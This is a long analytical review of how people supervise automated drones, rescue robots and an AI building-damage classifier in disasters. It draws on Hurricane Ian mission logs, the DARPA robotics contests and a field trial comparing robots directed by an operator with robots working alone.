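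In *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues report a wide consensus that automation must take over low-level control before one person can supervise several drones. They add that researchers had done little to analyse the hazards this creates.

Automatic control is not enough to let one person run several robots if the mission is meant to let people look, as it often is in disasters. An engineer judging a cracked pillar needs to study it for as long as the judgement takes, even if the drone flies itself perfectly. Interaction time then fills most of the flight, and the fan-out stays close to one. There may also be little for extra robots to do, as at the World Trade Center, where crews used robots in only eight voids.

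Supervising several robots is easier when the operator can delegate a complete task and each robot can stop safely if something goes wrong. Remotely supervised self-driving vehicles are a favourable case because roads are much more orderly than rubble. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* reports on a study that put the number at five. Clear and timely information helped the operators, but too many messages distracted them. In disaster robotics, one supervisor could direct a whole team in the DARPA contest, though an operator in the trials by Robinson and colleagues thought four robots would be the limit in half an hour.

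Drone mapping also looks like a good candidate. If a drone flies its route alone for 15 minutes and needs three minutes of preparation and checks, then by the fan-out formula one person can run six. But if a rescue helicopter approaches, all six may have to get out of its way at once. At 20 seconds per drone, the operator reaches the last one after 100 seconds, by which time a helicopter flying at 180 kilometres an hour has covered five kilometres. A single command that moves all the drones would remove this delay. The formula would then underestimate how many drones one person can run, because it is based on every robot needing separate attention.

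One pilot could then do the work of six, but someone would still have to check the data from all six drones. So a crew that needs fewer pilots may need more data managers, a trade-off familiar to people who review AI-written code.

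## Do people notice when the automation is wrong?

When software flies a drone, a person still has to notice the software's mistakes. The mission logs from Hurricane Ian are a rare record of how drone crews managed this in a real disaster. Murphy and colleagues found 51 human errors on the 34 missions of the first four days, and only three missions had none. Four missions failed terminally, and 27 delivered late or degraded data. The study covers about three-quarters of the missions in the response, which Manzini and colleagues put at 281 flights on 44 missions.

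### What the crews got wrong

Murphy and colleagues call an error procedural if the squad didn't follow the rules for its mission, data or flight safety, and skill-based if the squad configured or controlled the drone wrongly.

| Phase of the mission | Procedural errors | Skill-based errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Flight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After the flight | 33 | 2 | 35 |
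| All phases | 35 | 16 | 51 |

Most of the procedural errors were wrong file names and formats. The study gives no total for these, but subtracting the other errors it lists leaves 33 of the 51. Each took a data manager little time to correct, but the corrections piled up when the squads returned and delayed data the commander needed for planning that evening. Another ten errors occurred because the crew had not set the drone to save a file showing where it flew.

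That leaves eight errors. One squad surveyed an area nobody had asked about, and on two missions, squads without mapping training tried to map by hand. The other five caused the four terminal failures. Human error occurred on 31 of 34 missions, but most of the errors were clerical, and the terminal failures matter much more for judging supervision.

One of the unnoticed failures happened on a manual flight. The squad forgot to start recording, then checked its data after landing and didn't notice that there was none. People can overlook a failure even when they are flying manually.

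More reminders might not have helped much. Every squad had trained or deployed with the task force in the previous 12 months, the leader reviewed the procedures at the start, and each mission came with a slip stating the expected format. Even so, procedural errors after the flight rose from 0.8 per mission on the first day to 1.3 on the fourth. Murphy and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. Another possible reason is that different squads were making the errors. Law enforcement squads had no recorded errors in the first two days and 16 of the 20 on the third, which may only mean that they had just started flying. The study doesn't report how many missions each squad flew, so we can't tell.

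### Three cameras that pointed the wrong way

The other three terminal failures occurred on autonomous mapping missions, which need the camera to point straight down. On all three, the software bug tilted the camera after take-off. The drone still flew the correct route and took pictures at the correct intervals, but none of the pictures were usable. The camera view was on the pilot's screen, but nobody acted on it. Each failure delayed the mapping by a day, over large areas that the commander particularly wanted to see.

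Murphy and colleagues count these as human errors, although the software caused the fault, because the pilots failed to recognise the problem and fly again with other available software. They see a lack of "meaningful supervisory control" and fear that the pilots over-trusted the drone, assuming that everything worked because the navigation did.

The fault may have been harder to spot than the study suggests, though over-trust is still plausible. Murphy and colleagues call the difference between a camera pointing down and one pointing at the horizon obvious. An earlier paper on the Hurricane Ian data, by some of the same researchers, put the tilt at about 45 degrees and counted two ruined missions instead of three. At 45 degrees, the horizon is out of the picture unless the camera's vertical field of view is at least 90 degrees. The pilot would have seen roofs and walls at an angle, much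 as in ordinary drone video. Most squads used the mapping software less often than they flew by hand, and a pilot who seldom makes maps might not have known that this view was wrong.

The pilot may also have been watching the drone instead of the screen. If that was the reason, a warning about over-trust would do little good, and it would be better to make another squad member responsible for watching the screen.

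A quick look was worth the effort. Suppose it takes five seconds and a ruined mission wastes a 12-hour working day, or 43,200 seconds. Looking then saves time on average if the fault occurs on more than one flight in 8,640. In the Hurricane Ian deployment, the fault ruined three of 20 autonomous missions.

The three failures happened on three consecutive days, from 30 September to 2 October. The study doesn't report whether the later squads had heard about the first failure. If they hadn't, an announcement at the next morning's briefing might have saved two days of work. Part of the problem would then be how the task force shared news of faults, regardless of what the pilots were looking at.

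### What the logs leave out

The count of three in-flight errors is almost certainly too low, because the logs can miss mistakes made in the air. It also excludes the three camera failures, which the study's tables list under preparation even though the pilots could have noticed them at any time during the flight.

It is also impossible to tell from the logs how often pilots caught the fault. If a pilot saw the tilted picture, straightened the camera and carried on, the mission produced good data and left no trace of the problem. The pilots' catch rate could have been zero, if the bug affected only the three missions that failed, or 85%, if it affected all 20 autonomous missions and they caught it on 17. Measuring how well the pilots supervised their drones would require a count of the faults they corrected, which nobody kept.

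Murphy and colleagues compare 26 errors on 20 autonomous flights with 25 on 17 manual ones and conclude that neither style inherently leads to fewer errors. (The flights add up to 37 because three missions used both styles.) But a pilot can mislabel a file whichever way the drone flew, so the totals are little help in judging autonomy. Autonomous flights had four skill-based errors and manual flights had 12, mostly because the missing location files usually belonged to manual flights.

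Terminal failures, by contrast, ended a larger share of autonomous flights (three of 20, or 15%) than manual ones (one of 17, or 6%). If the four failures had been distributed at random among the 37 flights, three or more would have been on autonomous flights 37% of the time. Autonomous flights were also used for mapping, and manual ones for inspecting damage. The numbers are too small, and the jobs too different, to show which style is safer.

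Asking the pilots afterwards might not have settled whether they were paying attention. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes research at Macquarie University in Australia, which found that people using automated driving systems overestimated their situation awareness and their readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

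### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why people supervise automation badly. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

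Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The squad that checked a missing recording may have done something similar.

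Taking over is also hard because operators' skills fade without practice and they lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time, and probably has to deal with an unusual fault. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

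Bainbridge calls it an impossible task to check a computer that was given decisions because it makes them better than people do. The person checking can't follow every decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is unclear why anyone should rely on it for the check.

The half-hour limit does not explain the camera failures very well. The bug tilted the camera after take-off, so the squad could have noticed it with one look at the start of the flight, without sustained attention. Her advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" is more relevant. If the drone had veered off course, the squad would probably have noticed at once. Instead, only one function failed, and the mission looked successful because the others worked normally.

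The software could have made the failure obvious by comparing the camera's angle with the planned angle and not starting the route if they differed. Bainbridge favours alarms for rare faults, though she asks who will notice when the alarm itself stops working. A pilot who also looks at the picture gives some protection against that. But Bainbridge also cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

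*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, arguing that it becomes harder for a person to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable. It also argues that overseeing a system weakens the abilities needed to oversee it, which is similar to Bainbridge's point about fading skills. Measuring the size of these effects requires experiments.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

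In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that more automation helps while it works but makes things worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them wrote.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Software that recommends an action counts as more automated than software that only analyses information, for example, and software that also carries out the action counts as more automated still. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how people did, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. For each pair of conditions, the rankings either agree or disagree about the order. With *A* agreements and *D* disagreements,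 and ignoring ties, the rank correlation is

τ = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D*)

It runs from −1 to +1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

A correlation of −0.34 means that people with more automation did worse after a failure in about 67% of comparisons and better in 33%. It measures how consistent the effect is, but not how large. If every increase in automation made people only one second slower, the correlation would be −1.

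The trade-off was much sharper when the automation helped to choose the action as well as analysing information. The correlation with performance after a failure was then −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on just two experiments, so it is suggestive at best.

The measure of performance after a failure also addresses a slightly different problem from the one at Hurricane Ian. In those experiments, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. The drone pilots never had to take over, because they didn't realise anything was wrong. The situation awareness figure is closer to their case because it includes errors such as following wrong advice without noticing, but that correlation is weaker, and only five of the 11 experiments found a loss of awareness. Most participants were students, who may supervise a machine differently from people who do it for a living.

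Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, and the expected effect on workload and the expected drop in performance after a failure did not appear.

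Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. The automation was a computer system that helped crews follow procedures, and it never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant that did not close, and a working computer system might well help a crew deal with that. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, but a crew could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews per condition, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a real effect. The crews also reported more trouble staying involved when the automation did more.

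The objection about the valve seems strong, because the disagreement is about what happens when the automation fails. But the reply comes from researchers defending their own theory, and pointing out flaws in one experiment does not show that the effect exists among professionals. The researchers accept that this is still an open question. The drone pilots at Hurricane Ian don't closely match the participants in either kind of study, because they were experienced pilots but many were relative novices with the software that failed.

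### An AI that grades damaged buildings

A pilot can see where a drone is going during automated flight, but people may have no quick way to check an automated interpretation of pictures. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they call the first operational use in a disaster of an AI model that assesses building damage in drone pictures. Florida's responders used it after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

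The system places existing building outlines on a map made from the drone's pictures, and the model assigns a damage category to each pixel. The system then adds up the results for the pixels inside each outline and gives the building one label: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed. A fifth label covers outlines with no building in them.

The team trained and tested the model on 21,716 buildings that 130 people had labelled in pictures from ten earlier disasters. To find out how it would cope with a new disaster, they tested it on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that they had left out of the training. They scored it with a measure called macro F1. For each category, precision *P* is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall *R* is the share of the buildings in that category that it finds. The score is

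F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The best of eight models had a macro F1 (the average F1 score across the five categories) of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. A model that found 60% of the destroyed buildings, and was right half the time when it applied that label, would score about 0.55 for that category. The best model was much better than chance but far from good enough to be used alone to decide who gets help.

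The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds each. But Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* that the pictures typically took about a day to reach the researchers who ran it. Eighteen minutes is a little over 1% of a day, so even an instant model would have saved almost no time. After Hurricane Helene, someone had to carry one map to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers couldn't run the model on it until the drone crews had left.

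### Who could check the labels?

The researchers inspected all of the model's output before it went to emergency managers. After Hurricane Helene, they judged the model's labels for Dekle Beach, Florida, to be invalid and did not send them out. The field team had reduced the Dekle Beach map to 15 megabytes to send it over a weak connection, so each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres in another map from the same storm.

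Later, they ran the model on the full-resolution map, and 82.6% of the labels changed. They also found that the building outlines did not line up with the pictures. After they moved the outlines into place by hand, 39.1% of the labels changed. These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected, so the sample is very small and comes from one site. Nobody knew the true damage, so the percentages only measure how often two runs of the model disagreed. The deployment paper describes the 39.1% as a loss of performance, which overstates the result because some of the labels may have been wrong both times.

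The model labelled every building, whether or not the picture was good enough. The people who caught the problem at Dekle Beach had built the system and knew what kind of picture it needed. An emergency manager would have had much less information to judge by. During Debby, the one map specialist available at an operations centre was soon overloaded, so managers asked for spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses. These are easier to use than a map, but someone who reads only "major damage" beside an address can't see that the building's outline lies partly on the neighbour's garden.

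Practitioners also showed little interest in the model's accuracy. The team trained 91 of them from 57 agencies and got only one question about how it had evaluated the model. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit into their existing work. They may have trusted the model too much, but they may also have asked little because the training had already covered its limits and typical errors. The answers to a survey afterwards don't suggest blind trust either. Of the 21 who responded, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and one answered "no".

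Checking every label is realistic for 415 buildings. At 30 seconds each, it would take one person about three and a half hours, which is short compared with the day spent waiting for the pictures. It is less realistic after a large hurricane. Researchers have labelled 14,268 buildings in the area drones photographed after Hurricane Ian. At the same speeds, the model would need about ten hours to assess them and one person would need 119 hours to check them.

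A small random sample would reveal some problems much sooner. If a fault spoils 39% of the labels on a map, a person who checks ten buildings has a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If only 2% of the labels are wrong, the chance is 18%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a fault that affects a whole map, but it is unlikely to find a single family's ruined house that the model has marked as undamaged.

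The system's colour coding could also mislead the person checking its results. Undamaged buildings are green and destroyed ones are red, so a hurried reviewer may look at the red ones and skip the green. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found a comparable problem in simulated air traffic control. The software highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and participants missed more failures of the main automation when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on it to decide where to look. A reviewer could avoid this by judging some buildings before seeing the model's labels.

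Manzini, Perali and Murphy think human oversight is the only practical safeguard for now, but they don't think their own team can keep providing it. They want the model to flag when it is likely to be wrong. At Dekle Beach, a warning that the map's resolution was too low would have been useful, and the model could have produced it without any information about the damage.

### When two pictures of the same house disagree

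A person who checks a model's output against the same picture the model used can only catch errors that the picture reveals. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of picture matters in *Now you see it, Now you don't*. They compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People assigned all the labels, using the same damage scale for both sources.

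The drone and satellite labels disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings, even though the researchers picked a satellite picture that agreed with the drone whenever there was one. When they instead used the satellite picture taken closest in time to the drone's, the labels disagreed for 32%. Two satellite pictures of the same building led to different labels only 7.4% of the time, so careless labelling of the satellite pictures can't explain most of the gap.

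Damage usually looked less severe in satellite pictures than in drone pictures. Among buildings labelled as having major damage in the drone pictures, the satellite label was minor or no damage more than twice as often as it was major damage. The number of buildings labelled as destroyed was similar in both, probably because a collapsed house is easy to recognise even in a blurry picture.

Nobody compared the drone labels with inspections on the ground, so we can't assume they are correct just because the pictures are sharper. A flood, for example, can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact. We can still work out a minimum error rate, because whenever two labels disagree, at least one is wrong. The error rates of the two sources must therefore add up to at least 29%, so at least one source is wrong for at least 14.5% of the buildings. A model that reproduced that source's labels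 perfectly would get a perfect score when tested against them and still be wrong about at least one building in seven.

The labelling took far more checking than there is time for during a disaster. For the satellite pictures, reviewers first rejected or edited 41% of the image tiles. A committee of at least two people then discussed every view of every building and changed another 24% of the labels. A single emergency manager who glances at the model's output will probably catch far fewer errors.

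People have already relied too heavily on drone pictures, even without AI. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used them to avoid sending inspectors to houses. According to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite, people mislabelled the damage, so houses that owners could have repaired were demolished. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. Inspectors at the houses might have caught the mistakes in time.

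## Do missions go better with more autonomy, or with a person in charge?

In the most direct comparison so far, robots found slightly more objects when an expert operator directed them than when they worked on their own, but one bad run accounts for most of the difference. Robinson and colleagues used software from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021. By then, robots were much more independent than in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, where no robot could do a single task entirely by itself.

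### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA set up the Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima accident. In the final, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross debris or rough ground, and climb stairs. DARPA degraded the radio link for most of the indoor tasks.

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compared the teams' accounts of their runs with videos of the contest. No robot was fully teleoperated. An operator typically marked an object, such as the valve, in a camera picture or laser scan. The software planned the robot's steps and kept it balanced, and the operator could correct a footstep. Klamt, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) note in *Supervised Autonomous Locomotion and Manipulation for Disaster Response with a Centaur-like Robot* that the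 winning robot had three operators with different jobs. According to The Robot Report, the second-place team could vary its robot's level of autonomy, so that a person could take control when the robot seemed stuck.

Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a restart, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues think time pressure was partly to blame. They found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but hurrying caused trouble for the operators. They attribute both the robots' good performance and many of the failures to operators. The teams' accounts can't show which effect was larger, because nobody counted the failures that operators prevented.

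Operators on the German team NimbRo, which came fourth, corrected one error and caused another. *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018) describes how the robot was slightly out of line when it began cutting the wall, so its programmed motion left some of the material in place. An operator noticed and moved the arm upwards by hand, which broke the wall and completed the task. In the second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion. The robot failed to get out of the car, and the team had to restart it in front of the door. The team admits that its controls offered no protection against dangerous commands. Software that refused motions unsuited to the current task might have prevented the operator's error in the second run while still allowing the manual correction in the first.

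*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a safeguard of this kind that their own team used. The software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the current motion if the robot was about to tip over. During the drilling task, the robot nearly pushed itself over, but it froze and the operator moved it back to a stable position. The software only had to recognise the danger, because stopping gave the operator time to work out the recovery. The robot did not fall in either of its two runs.

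The same team also relied on its operators too much. On the second day, it lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes, a tenth of the available time, while the robot stood in front of the stairs. Another team's robot reportedly lost its link while driving and crashed the car. DARPA had promised full communication in both places, so the teams had not prepared for a lost link. Atkeson and colleagues write that they could easily have programmed their robot to act by itself when the link failed.

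### One supervisor for a team of robots

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams had to expect to lose contact with their robots. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), which describes the entry from the Australian research agency CSIRO and its partners, calls autonomy essential underground because communication is so limited. The rules allowed only one person to command the robots during a run, so the teams' use of a single supervisor doesn't prove that one is the right number.

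The final took place in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. Teams had an hour to find 40 objects, including mannequins, backpacks, phones and pockets of gas. Four members of each team could prepare the robots beforehand, but then had to leave the decisions to the supervisor.

Each robot explored by building a map and looking for frontiers, the boundaries between mapped and unmapped space. It chose a promising frontier, planned a safe path there, extended its map and chose again. At first, though, CSIRO's supervisor chose the robots' waypoints by hand, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

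CSIRO's team found directed autonomy most effective. The supervisor could mark a region to search first, and apply that priority either to everything inside the region or to every path that crossed it. The second option was useful for unexplored tunnels, because the supervisor could mark the entrance without knowing how far the tunnel went. Robots also swapped maps when they met, so one could finish exploring a branch that another had left or carry another's data back towards the base.

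The winning team, CERBERUS, supervised its robots more closely. Its supervisor let a robot explore out of contact for 5 to 13 minutes before it had to return and report, and the return could take as long as the outward trip. The regular returns gave him chances to redirect the robots but also more to do. The American team MARBLE gave its robots more independence. Biggie and colleagues report that its four robots ran by themselves for the whole hour apart from five interventions.

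CERBERUS and CSIRO found 23 objects each, and MARBLE came third with 18. CERBERUS won the tie because it had scored its last point earlier. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the CSIRO entry. The teams also used different robots, sensors and software, so the five-object gap doesn't measure the effect of closer supervision.

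An accident in the winning run shows more clearly what the supervisor added. DARPA had installed obstacles that could block a passage after a robot had gone through it. Two CERBERUS robots tried to return the way they had come, but the path was blocked. Their software would keep trying until the supervisor cancelled the attempt. One robot was in radio contact, so he cancelled its attempt and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other was out of contact, and he didn't realise that it was still working but stuck. It stayed there until the end of the run. Figures in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* imply that this robot was active for only about 18 of its 57 minutes on the course, although it still found eight objects.

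The supervisor freed the first robot, but a simple software change could have freed both. After several failed attempts, a robot could mark the passage as closed and look for another way. The designers had left that decision to the supervisor, who could not always make it.

A similar problem arose with relay nodes. CERBERUS's robots carried eight radio relays but dropped only three. The supervisor had to decide where to place each one and was too busy to do so. More relays would have kept him connected to the robots and delivered their reports sooner. The team concluded that robots should decide when to drop a relay. CSIRO also left relay placement to its operator, because the right place depends on several factors.

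### Too many detections for one person

A robot's software has to recognise objects in places it has never seen, often in smoke or darkness. If it reports only high-confidence detections, it misses too many objects, so the teams accepted many false alarms and had a person check them. Each team could send DARPA only 45 reports for the 40 objects.

CSIRO's robots tracked each detection's position on the map, so they sent the operator far fewer candidates without losing sensitivity. MARBLE's software combined detections before a person checked them. CERBERUS also grouped gas readings by place, but its robots sent a new report whenever the estimated position changed. The team had set the alarm at half the carbon dioxide level in DARPA's specification to get early warning of a leak. As one robot approached the gas, it sent 30 reports within five minutes.

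These reports joined a queue that the supervisor had to work through in order while also directing the robots. He scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. The low threshold might have been sensible for a robot with nothing else to report, but here it delayed reports about other objects.

The supervisor's checking was still valuable. He spotted one of the 23 objects himself in a robot's video and corrected the software's label for two more. Without those three points, CERBERUS would have lost to CSIRO. But the team used all 45 of its reports, so 22 scored nothing even after he had checked them. He may have been unable to catch some of these errors, since a report also failed if the robot's map put the object in the wrong place.

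### Twelve missions with and without a person in charge

The contest never tested the same robots without their supervisor. Robinson and colleagues first looked for the supervisor's influence in the logs of four hour-long runs in Australian caves. The operators steered by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The robots detected 14 of the 16 objects found, and the operators identified the other two by inspecting the map. This suggested that the robots might manage almost as well alone.

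The team then ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane. Each mission had 16 hidden objects and three or four ground robots, some on tracks and some on legs. The two expert operators had each done about 100 earlier runs. An operator first directed the robots through a course, then watched them explore the same course by themselves. The course changed each day.

| Missions | Objects found with a person directing | Objects found by the robots alone |
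|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

Robinson and colleagues report 81 objects for the robots alone. The difference probably comes from two objects in mission 8 that the operator confirmed just after time ran out. With a person directing, the robots also covered about 11% more ground and found their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds when working alone.

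Having a person direct the robots also had drawbacks. On average, operators took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection when they were directing the robots and 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only watching. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it when directing, compared with 31 seconds when watching. They also rated the directed missions as significantly more demanding, mentally and physically, and as needing more effort.

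For a rescuer, the delay could cancel out the benefit of a faster search. Each course contained one mannequin representing a survivor. The mission tables show that robots directed by an operator detected it after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds, almost a minute sooner than robots working alone. But the operator first looked at the detection after an average of 6 minutes 13 seconds, 17 seconds later than when the robots worked alone. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture for another ten minutes. The operators had no particular reason to hurry, because an object was worth a point no matter when they reported it. In a real search, software could put possible survivors at the top of the list.

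### How much of the difference was due to the operator?

Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 objects that separate the totals in the table. An added obstacle had created a narrow gap, and the robots working alone did not reach the part of the course beyond it. One of them passed a tight spot but then stopped because the software generated no further task there. The operator thought a short push by hand or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. Without these two missions, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

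The directed team won three of the six pairs and tied the other three. If directing the robots made no difference, the directed team would still win all three untied pairs by chance one time in eight. If we count the two late finds, the robots working alone win one of the pairs. The trial is therefore too small to show a reliable advantage in the number of objects found.

The results do suggest that the operator protected the team against a very bad run, although the evidence comes from only one such run. Directed missions found 14 to 16 objects, while the robots alone found seven to 16. They found seven in mission 6 and 14 on the same course in mission 8, so the software could cope with that course but did not do so every time. An average doesn't show this protection, which matters more in a disaster, where a crew may have only one chance to search.

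The directed mission always came first, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The operator already knew the course when he checked the detections from the robots working alone, and this could explain part of the faster checking and lower workload. The robots might also have been in worse condition for the second mission, which would exaggerate the operator's advantage. Alternating the order would have dealt with both problems.

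The robots did not work entirely alone either. A person confirmed each detection, a safety pilot followed each robot, and the crew had placed the radio relays in advance. The operator was not allowed to correct a wrong label or position in these missions, although he could when he was directing the robots. One operator said he would have scored two more points in mission 2 if he had been able to step in. Part of the directed team's advantage may therefore come from correcting detections rather than from directing the robots. A third set of missions, in which the operator could correct detections but not direct the robots, would have separated the two effects.

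The safety results are very weak evidence either way, since two safety events happened in the directed missions and three in the others. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with a person in charge and one per 371 minutes without. These intervals appear to be about twice as long as they should be. Each set of six missions used 19 robots for half an hour, or 570 minutes of robot time in total, which gives one event per 285 minutes with a person in charge and one per 190 minutes without.

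### When taking over does harm

One operator recalled an earlier cave run, outside the trial, in which the operators lost confidence in the autonomy and took manual control. The robots rolled over and were damaged. He thought the software had since improved enough that operators should trust it. We don't know what the robots would have done on their own, so the story is better evidence that taking over is risky than that the software would have succeeded.

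The interviews suggest why operators step in when they don't need to. They couldn't always tell what a robot was trying to do, and sometimes a strange choice turned out well. Impatience was another reason, since a person with a joystick could drive faster than the software. One operator said he wanted to intervene more on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood. Watching without being allowed to help was less stressful but more frustrating.

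A takeover is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it is likely to cost. If it saves *s* seconds of the robot's time, takes *t* seconds of the operator's and adds a probability *q* of disabling the robot for the remaining *L* seconds, and if we value everyone's time equally, the operator should take over when

*s* > *t* + *qL*

Suppose a robot is about to lose a minute at a narrow gap. The operator could drive it through in 20 seconds, but this adds a 5% risk of tipping it over and losing all the remaining time. With 15 minutes left, the expected loss from taking over is 20 + 0.05 × 900 = 65 seconds, which is more than a minute, so he should leave the robot alone. With five minutes left, the expected loss falls to 35 seconds, so he should take over.

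The legged robots in the trial couldn't get up after a fall, so an early fall could mean losing the rest of the mission. In mission 7, one had fallen and a tracked robot was making slow progress as time ran out. The operator took the joystick, which fits the rule. But the formula doesn't account for the other robots' needs, and the operator pointed out that he could do nothing else while steering. It also leaves out anyone the robot might injure or trap.

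After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One suggested that new operators should begin by watching such runs. This might keep them from stepping in too early, but they should also see a run like mission 6, because watching only successes could teach them to wait too long before intervening.

### Why disaster crews still rely on people

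In 2004, David Woods and his colleagues proposed "(Robin) Murphy's Law", named after the disaster roboticist. Under this law, any robot deployment will fall short of the autonomy its designers wanted, which will create or worsen a shortage of ways for people and robots to coordinate. If designers expect a robot to handle everything, they have little reason to build good controls for the person who must help when it can't.

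This is a warning from experience, not a law established by measurement. It fits the 2024 deployment at the German chemical plant, where the crew had to remove the robot's autonomy module and steer by hand. It fits CERBERUS less well, because its robots explored largely as planned and failed in a situation the designers had not foreseen. Some teams at the Robotics Challenge made the opposite mistake. They relied on people and left out autonomy that would have helped when they lost contact with their robots.

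Real emergencies also change more than a contest does. Ray and colleagues (2022) reviewed 114 incidents in which a technical rescue team used drones between 2016 and 2021, including searches, evidence collection, police operations, wildfires and building fires. The drone's task could change during an incident, though one team's calls may not be typical. The Subterranean Challenge left out such changes, since its robots had a fixed list of objects to find and one goal for the whole hour. In a real emergency, an incident commander may stop a search halfway through and ask whether a roof will hold.

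Contest teams also prepare far more than most responders can. CERBERUS spent 86 days testing in mines, caves and other sites before the final, and checked its main systems every week. It had half an hour to set up for each run, while crews at the World Trade Center had about two minutes.

Drones routinely fly mapping routes by themselves, but operators still steered the snake-shaped robots in Venezuela in 2026. Even a robot that can cross a collapsed building without help may be unable to determine which of two rooms the rescuers need to see.

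These differences support giving people and robots separate jobs instead of asking which is better overall. Tony Stentz, who led the team that came third in the Robotics Challenge, told MIT Technology Review that the real advance was in robots and people working together, each doing what they were good at. In the Brisbane trial, the robots were good at spreading out and covering ground. The operators were better at noticing that part of a tunnel was unexplored, or that an area was too dangerous for a second robot.

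The division is not fixed, however. Robots sometimes detected things that operators missed, and in missions 11 and 12 the robots alone found all 16 objects about four minutes faster. The operator said afterwards that the robots had done exactly what he would have done. Klamt and colleagues make a related case for robots with many joints, which are exhausting to steer directly. They gave operators several levels of control, from moving a wrist to telling the robot to pick up a tool, because nobody knows in advance which tasks the software can handle.

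### The case for more autonomy

Those who want more autonomy can reply that many failures blamed on robots came from designs that still depended on a person. The CERBERUS robot that stayed trapped needed a person's permission to give up, and its team's relays stayed on board because nobody had time to order their release. Biggie and colleagues designed MARBLE's robots to continue without contact and to use a link when they had one. This is surely the right approach if the link is likely to fail.

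A software fix for the fault that stopped the robots in mission 6 would also help every robot running the new version, whereas each new operator would have to learn about the fault separately. One operator said that the autonomy had advanced significantly in the previous six to 12 months. The software in the trial was designed for underground spaces, and it had trouble with large outdoor areas because it registered them as huge frontiers. A trial in tunnels might have been a fairer test, and newer software could give a different result.

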